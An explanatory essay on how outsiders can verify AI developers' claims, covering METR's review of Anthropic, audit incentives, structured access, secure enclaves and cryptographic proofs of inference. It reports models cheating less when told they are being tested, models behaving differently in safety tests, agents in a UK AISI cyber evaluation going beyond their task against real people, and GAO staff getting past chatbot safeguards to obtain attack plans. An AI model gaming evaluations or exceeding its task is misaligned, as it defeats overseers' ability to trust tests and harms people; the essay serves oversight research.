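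METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. For example, if the rate doubled, AI would have added 80% of the old rate and other factors 20%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's staff rated AI's effect on their own work much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run, and the experiment may not work.

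News reports simplified the finding, in another example of the auditors' expectations gap. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was about performance on well-specified tasks, and METR considered the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

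### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR disclosed at the top of its report that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but let METR disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

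Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the material had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research.

This is a serious reason for secrecy. If Anthropic has solved a problem that still holds up its rivals, publishing the solution would help them commercially and might make AI development as a whole more dangerous. But the same details would show how close Anthropic is to automating its research, which is what the public most needs to know.

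METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Without the redacted evidence, readers have mainly a benchmark trend that could fit a 10% speedup or nearly a tripling. Confidence in a speedup near twofold therefore depends a lot on trusting METR.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so the team probably didn't just find what it was looking for. But the finding was convenient for Anthropic in one way, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September, partly because AI was increasingly building its own successors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators read the redacted evidence without having to publish it.

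### Anthropic's factor of two

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public text of its August Risk Report, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

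METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.4. Anthropic removed the number and the admission that it might be wrong, and the remaining text sounded much more reassuring. An outsider with only the public text had no way to notice the omissions.

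The difference may have mattered under Anthropic's own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading its assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A compliance claim can depend on which side of such a threshold a company places itself, and here the estimate was so close to two that the side depended largely on the choice of words.

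### Checking the procedure or the conclusion

A procedural review checks whether the company did what it said it would do, such as running a test, getting a sign-off or publishing a report on time. A company can pass this review and still fail a substantive one, which examines whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report made substantive criticisms. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.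 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of those fields. If METR had only had Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

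A review that only checked procedure might have passed the February report, since Anthropic had run a survey, written up its reasoning and reached a conclusion. A bare "pass" or "fail" from METR would also have misled readers, because the report's conclusion was probably right but its argument was poor. Readers who know this can believe the claim about Opus 4.6 and still be wary of the next report that uses the same methods.

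Procedural reviews have the advantage that two competent auditors are likely to agree on whether a test took place, without having to settle a scientific dispute first. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the concern that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before there is much to verify them against. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

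For now, that makes substantive reviews more valuable and more dependent on who writes them. An auditor's opinion about a weak argument is useful mainly if readers can see the auditor's reasons. METR gave its reasons in the February case, but it couldn't give many of the most important ones in the November assessment.

### When a company can suppress the report

Suppose the outsider in the earlier example, who is 80% confident that a company complies, learns that an audit found no violation. If the audit flags 70% of violators and mistakenly flags 5% of compliant companies, a clean report is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, times as likely if the company complies as if it doesn't. The report raises the odds of compliance from 4 to 1 to about 12.7 to 1, and the outsider's confidence to about 93%, compared with 81% after the company's bare claim.

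An adverse report has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.07, so it cuts confidence to 22%. A company that expects such a report has a strong reason to want a publication veto.

Now suppose that half of all companies commission an audit, whether or not they comply, and that they publish clean reports and suppress adverse ones. Outsiders don't know who commissioned an audit. A compliant company publishes nothing if it had no audit or if the audit flagged it by mistake:

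0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

For a violator, the probability of silence is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85

Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.525 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.62, and lowers confidence only from 80% to 71%. About 15% of the silent companies are hiding an adverse report, and the rest never had an audit.

| What the outsider learns | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
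| The auditor published a clean report | 3.2 | 93% |
| The auditor published an adverse report | 0.07 | 22% |
| No report appeared, and nobody knows whether there was an audit | 0.62 | 71% |
| No report appeared from an audit that had finished | 0.07 | 22% |

Auditors could remedy the problem in the last row with little effort by announcing every audit when it began and again when it ended. Suppressing an adverse report would then be nearly as damaging as publishing it, and the announcements wouldn't disclose any confidential evidence. A silent exit, which METR allowed in its four-company pilot, has the opposite effect because it hides that an audit took place.

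In this example, a veto does not weaken a clean report, because the company has only one audit. But a company with a veto can also block a bad report and hire another auditor. A violator that hired three auditors whose mistakes were independent would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report. If outsiders knew that companies hired three auditors and published only one clean report, that report would raise their confidence only to about 86%.

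METR published its October review, so Anthropic's veto can't have kept it hidden. But the veto makes it harder to tell whether an absence of other published reviews under similar terms means that none took place or that companies blocked them. Anthropic's agreement for the November assessment avoids much of this problem, because METR can report that material was redacted even when it can't report what the material was.

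These percentages are invented, and the example assumes that violators commission audits as often as compliant companies do. If violators tend to avoid audits, a company's silence is stronger evidence of a violation than the table shows.

### Who pays the auditor

In finance and many other fields, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

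The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

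Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the auditors to report their pollution.

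These figures show that an audit can add almost nothing to a company's bare claim of compliance. Even if every adverse reading under the old system was correct, the auditors caught only about 12% of the violators. A clean report would then have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.13, and would raise an outsider's confidence that the company is complying from 80% to about 82%.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. AI would also be harder to audit, because no instrument can measure a model's risk the way an engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Random assignment needs a large supply of competent auditors, and few organisations could do what METR did at Anthropic. Paying auditors from a common fund and having a second team repeat part of their work would be more practical than random assignment.

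METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it examines. It still needs their cooperation, which can create some of the same pressure as fees would.

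METR disclosed in its four-company report that it had offered companies a silent exit, partly to maintain good relationships with them, and had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing here suggests they were false, but a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted the comparisons.

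Personal ties are another concern. One member of the team behind the November assessment had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent and doesn't have enough staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

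The last point is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and its wording less informative than it should have been, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. Those findings hurt Anthropic, but they don't show what METR would do if publishing a finding was likely to end its access.

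Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also make companies justify ending an auditor's access, which would address Gyges's main objection better than replacing METR with another voluntary evaluator.

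### The White House accord and the new evaluators

AI companies have made public promises about outside evaluation. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

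The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, is easy to satisfy. A company that hired one firm to test one finished model could say it had partnered with an external evaluator. Amodei's own pledge in September was much more specific, committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

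OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only the access its project needs. For example, METR can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour during training, but only within one selected training run. OpenAI could therefore truthfully claim to honour the accord without giving evaluators employee-like access.

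The terms for Apollo are more useful than the general pledge. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

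Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This could keep an important remark out of the report. But it forces OpenAI to either attest to the information or decline, and if it declines, Apollo can tell readers that it did and how this limits the conclusions.

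## Testing a system without being given a copy

Few outsiders will ever work inside an AI company, as METR and Apollo Research have, so most have to test models remotely. Developers rarely send them a copy, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, share it or lose it to a thief. The alternative is structured access, which gives outsiders controlled ways to test or query a system without receiving a copy.

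The idea began as a way to release AI. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep their systems in the cloud and let people use them remotely, so that developers could limit what users did and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering the system. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside research on the most advanced models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report, among others, for the finding that existing interfaces lacked the depth and flexibility that much of this research needs. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed what was missing, including older versions of models, their internal workings and the ability to retrain them.

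Governments and companies have since built some of this. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested the model before its release. Some testers can now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that access was still inconsistent and that testers often couldn't verify what developers told them about a model.

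### What each kind of access can test

For each kind of access, the table gives one compliance claim that an evaluator can test and one that they can't. To "test" a claim here means to have a fair chance of exposing it if it is false. None of these kinds of access can prove that a model is safe.

| What the tester can use | A claim it can test | A claim it can't test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public product | "Our product refuses to help plan a bombing" | "Even without safeguards, the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack" |
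| An interface with safeguards removed | "Even without safeguards, the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack" | "No hidden phrase makes the model misbehave" |
| Internal activations and gradients | "No hidden phrase makes the model misbehave" | "Customers can't retrain the model to give dangerous help" |
| Fine-tuning | "Customers can't retrain the model to give dangerous help" | "We kept dangerous biology out of the training data" |
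| Training data and records | "We kept dangerous biology out of the training data" | "Our customers use the model lawfully" |

When the public product refuses a request, the model may be unable to help, it may have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. To find out which, a tester needs the filters turned off and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. If that version still fails at the task, it is much more likely that the model can't do it.

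The tester still only asks questions and reads answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so they have to guess which ones matter. They would almost certainly miss a hidden phrase that switches off a model's good behaviour. Black-box tests can also mislead. A hiring model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

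Activations are the numbers that pass through a model as it processes a request. Gradients measure how much the model's output would change if part of the input or model changed slightly. A tester looking for a dangerous prompt can use gradients to work out which changes bring the model closer to complying, instead of trying wordings at random. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe ways to use gradient patterns to find hidden triggers, and complain that black-box testing mostly amounts to "asking a machine whether it is safe".

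Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. If a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill, the developer had suppressed the skill rather than removed it. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues class basic fine-tuning as shallower access than full use of gradients because a developer can offer it through an ordinary interface. The order of the table is therefore not a strict ranking.

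Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to a company's documentation, code, data and internal test results. Only this kind of access shows what the company did, because questioning a model cannot reveal whether a committee met or a required test took place before release.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, which leaves open that an audit may need more. Black-box evidence is also easier to interpret than internal evidence. A pattern of activations needs an expert to interpret it, and experts may disagree, but anyone can see that a chatbot has explained how to build a bomb.

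Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its design. Someone who has learned how to defeat the model's filters could leak the method. Developers can reduce these risks by running testers' code on their own servers and returning the results without releasing the model's weights.

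Testers can cause harm as well as leaks. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that hesitates to give outsiders a model without safeguards may therefore be worried about harm during testing as well as its trade secrets.

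Short testing periods also limit what testers find. The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. Charnock and colleagues think testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that outside experts tested a model unless the developer adds what the experts could use and for how long.

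### The covert tests of four chatbots

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on 18 November 2026, is a good example of what testers can do with public access. In spring 2026, GAO staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO chose these four because they were the most used as of April, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios.

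All four platforms GAO tested produced feasible information for an attack, two for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for a physical attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. GAO's prompts set off safeguards on every platform, such as refusals and account suspensions, but its staff got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

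One success is enough to refute a claim that safeguards reliably prevent this kind of help. It doesn't show how often safeguards fail. It also doesn't show which company's are worst, because GAO labelled the platforms A to D and didn't give them all the same task. Bot Mutiny reports that company officials generally said they would keep improving safety.

The results also don't show that anyone broke SB 53. Neither an ordinary bomb nor a physical attack on the grid obviously fits any of the four kinds of risk in OpenAI's framework under that law, so OpenAI could have failed either of GAO's tests while still following its framework.

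If the chatbots had refused every time, the evidence would have been much weaker. A tester who makes 300 attempts has only about a 3% chance of seeing a failure in a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts. With 95% confidence, 300 refusals in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, and a 1% rate would produce 10,000 failures in a million attempts. That calculation also treats the attempts as a random sample, whereas a real attacker learns from each refusal. Public testing is therefore much better at disproving claims about safeguards than at confirming them.

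### Running secret tests on a secret model

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. If they send them through a developer's interface, the developer can read them, and the questions may end up in the training data of a later model. That model's score would then partly measure its memory of the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but testers have to trust that promise.

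A secure enclave, isolated hardware that can show which code it ran, lets the two sides combine their secrets without revealing them to each other. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The chip also encrypts everything in its memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it.

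A test goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester submit their code, and each approves what the other's code will do.
2. Both check that the enclave's signed fingerprint matches the software they expect.
3. The developer sends in the model through an encrypted connection.
4. The tester sends in the secret questions the same way.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

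The first step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out, so the other side can accept code it hasn't fully read.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and what is now UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the government's tests. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the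 same call and nothing was at stake.

The first test with real secrets came in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve, which no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights.

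AVERI still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Google's model depended on proprietary code that the project didn't have time to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of that code or confine it to the approved functions. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues disclose both problems, and AVERI knew about the first when it accepted the arrangement. The arrangement is better than a bare promise not to look at AVERI's questions, but Google helped verify the enclave that was meant to hide those questions from Google.

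Mistakes in the software are another danger. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in that system, eight of which might have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. Larger models will add more risks. The Gemini test ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model's design.

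An enclave protects the test questions, but it doesn't ensure that they are good or that anyone publishes the results. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published only the best result. The company could do the same with an enclave unless the tester kept a public record of every run.

### Who tests, what they test and whether the model notices

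Developers mostly choose who gets more than public access. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* also calls its agreements with the two governments' testing bodies voluntary. So these testers, like METR, depend on the companies' cooperation. GAO did not need permission, and the European Commission can appoint its own experts and demand access for them.

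The public doesn't learn much just because a government chose the testers. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models was secret and that only big companies had read it. If a model passes a review under secret rules, outsiders learn that officials were satisfied but not what would have made them object.

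The tested model may also differ from the one people use. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so a tester who gets 20 business days instead of five may have to start with an earlier version. Repeating some of the tests on the public product after release is a simple partial remedy. A large difference in the results would show that something had changed, though similar results wouldn't prove that the models were identical. Cryptographic proof that they were the same would be better.

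The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it appears to be in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when told in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. A single task also can't show how the model behaves in general.

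*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied at OpenAI behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the true aim of the test, or a false one, shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The two studies may be consistent, since the line peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, the concern is whether a model can guess what the tester wants to know, and a wrong guess can make a safe model look bad.

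*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. Testers therefore can't assume that only a few American models recognize tests.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can detect tests and behave well during them. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider is 80% confident that a model is safe, and that 80% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones fail a test. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the outsider's confidence to 95%. Now suppose that unsafe models detect half of the tests and behave well whenever they do. Only 40% of them then fail, and a pass raises confidence to about 86%. The pass is still useful, but an outsider who didn't know that models could detect tests would trust it too much.

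Deeper access may help because a tester who can read a model's activations doesn't have to rely entirely on its behaviour. Covert testing through the public product also helps because the requests arrive mixed in with everyone else's, although a strange enough request may still look like a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats fixed tests as one of three methods, alongside monitoring models during training and use, and adversarial audits that try to draw out bad behaviour.

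The most direct reply is to compare tests with real use, and Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. But the developer holds the records of real use and has good reason to protect its customers' privacy. Outsiders would have to rely on the developer's own figure, or on an auditor the developer allowed to see the records.

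## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about hidden systems

An outsider can't inspect a developer's private records, but cryptography can keep the developer from changing them undetected. The basic tool is a commitment. The developer runs a file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. When the developer later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and see whether it matches.

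A commitment would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have published the fingerprint of a memo recording the model's tiers, then shown the memo to California's attorney general when the complaint came. The attorney general would then have known that the memo existed by the release date.

An outsider could guess the contents of a short file from its hash. If the memo contained only "Tier 2", they could hash "Tier 1", "Tier 2" and "Tier 3" and see which matched. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the memo before hashing it. A company could also commit to three different memos and later reveal the most convenient one. A public log that accepts only one entry per model would prevent that.

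A company can commit to a long record and reveal only parts of it. It hashes each entry to produce a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. To show that an entry belonged to a log of a million entries, the company reveals that entry and about 20 fingerprints. An auditor could pick entries at random and check them without reading the rest.

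### Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design

Sometimes the claimant can never reveal the file. In that case, a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement about the secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) recount in a paper on applying it to nuclear weapons.

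A disarmament treaty might require an inspector to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead without learning its secret design. Earlier inspection systems measured the warhead and hid the measurements inside a device that showed only a green or red light. The host had to trust that the device wouldn't leak secrets, and the inspector had to trust that the host hadn't rigged it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never records the secret measurements.

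The host fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors, and does the same with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 counts to a particular detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead might add only 120 counts to another detector, behind a denser part, so the host preloads that one with 880. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design because that total was known in advance. If the host substitutes a fake that adds only 250 counts to the first detector, the total is 950 and the inspector notices.

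The host could try to cheat by preloading 750 for the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two arrays before the inspector chooses at random which one goes with the reference warhead and which with the test item. Suppose the host preloads 700 in one array and 750 in the other. If the inspector pairs the 700 array with the reference warhead, both totals are 1,000. Otherwise the reference warhead gives 1,050 and the fake gives 950. Preloading 750 in both arrays doesn't help, because the reference warhead would then always give 1,050.

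A cheating host therefore escapes detection in one round with probability 1/2, and in all five rounds with probability 1/32, about 3%. Slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015) list the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth. If the inspector announced the pairing in advance, no number of rounds would detect cheating.

Real neutron counts also vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, which is about 17 for 300 counts and 32 for 1,000. If the preload were exactly 700 every time, the totals would vary by about 17, and an inspector could infer the secret 300 from that. The preload must therefore vary by chance too, so that the total varies by about 32 whatever the design. A reading of 950 on a single detector could then be due to chance, but an average of 950 across 100 detectors could not.

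*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) described an earlier version of the scheme, which gave each pair of detectors the same random preload and compared the results. In computer simulations, removing 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core produced a clear mismatch. In both versions, the inspector learns whether the test item matches the reference. Somebody still has to establish that the reference is a real warhead, and the scheme can't show whether the host has other warheads hidden elsewhere.

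### From warheads to test scores

For an AI model, the secret is the weights and the measurement is a test. A developer could prove a score like this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The tester publishes the questions, the scoring code and the pass mark.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions and keeps a record of every calculation.
4. The developer publishes the answers, the score and a proof that the committed weights produced them.
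5. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint.

The developer has to commit before it sees the questions, or it could train a model specially to pass them. It then needs the questions to build the proof, so this method, unlike a secure enclave, can't keep them secret for the next test.

The checker can verify the proof without repeating the calculations. In systems such as the one in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the prover turns its record into polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. These have a required property only if every step in the record is correct, and the checker tests that property at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false record passes only if the random point is one of them. Solberg's system picks many of its points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Even with a polynomial of degree one million,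 a false record would pass such a test less than once in 10³¹ attempts.

The random point has the same purpose as the inspector's random pairing. The software usually computes the point by hashing what the prover has already committed to, so no live exchange is necessary. The prover can't predict the point, but it can keep altering its record and trying again, so designers have to make the chance of a false record passing small enough that even many attempts are unlikely to succeed.

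### How large a model can be

Researchers first proved test results for fairly small models. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 system by Tobin South and others in *Attestable Audits* that could attach a proof to a model's evaluation, but they consider such proofs orders of magnitude slower than the hardware methods they prefer. Also in 2024, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The developer can then answer an auditor's question about the data, such as whether it includes a particular copyrighted image, and prove that the answer is correct. ZkAudit worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than today's chatbots.

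Proof systems for language models have progressed quickly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) collects the published times for several, including ZKML and zkLLM from 2024 and the system described in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic announced a much larger one, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. "Inference" means running a finished model to get an answer.

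| System | Model, by number of parameters | Time to produce the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds on one graphics chip |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 220 seconds for a batch of 24 requests, on one graphics chip |
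| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one graphics chip |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and text length differ. But a proof for GPT-2 took an hour in 2024 and 22 seconds a year later, and FlashProve handles a model about 30 times as large as the one zkLLM handled. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation needed.

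Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the model's weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Producing a proof uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or about 94 times as much as running it on a fully loaded server.

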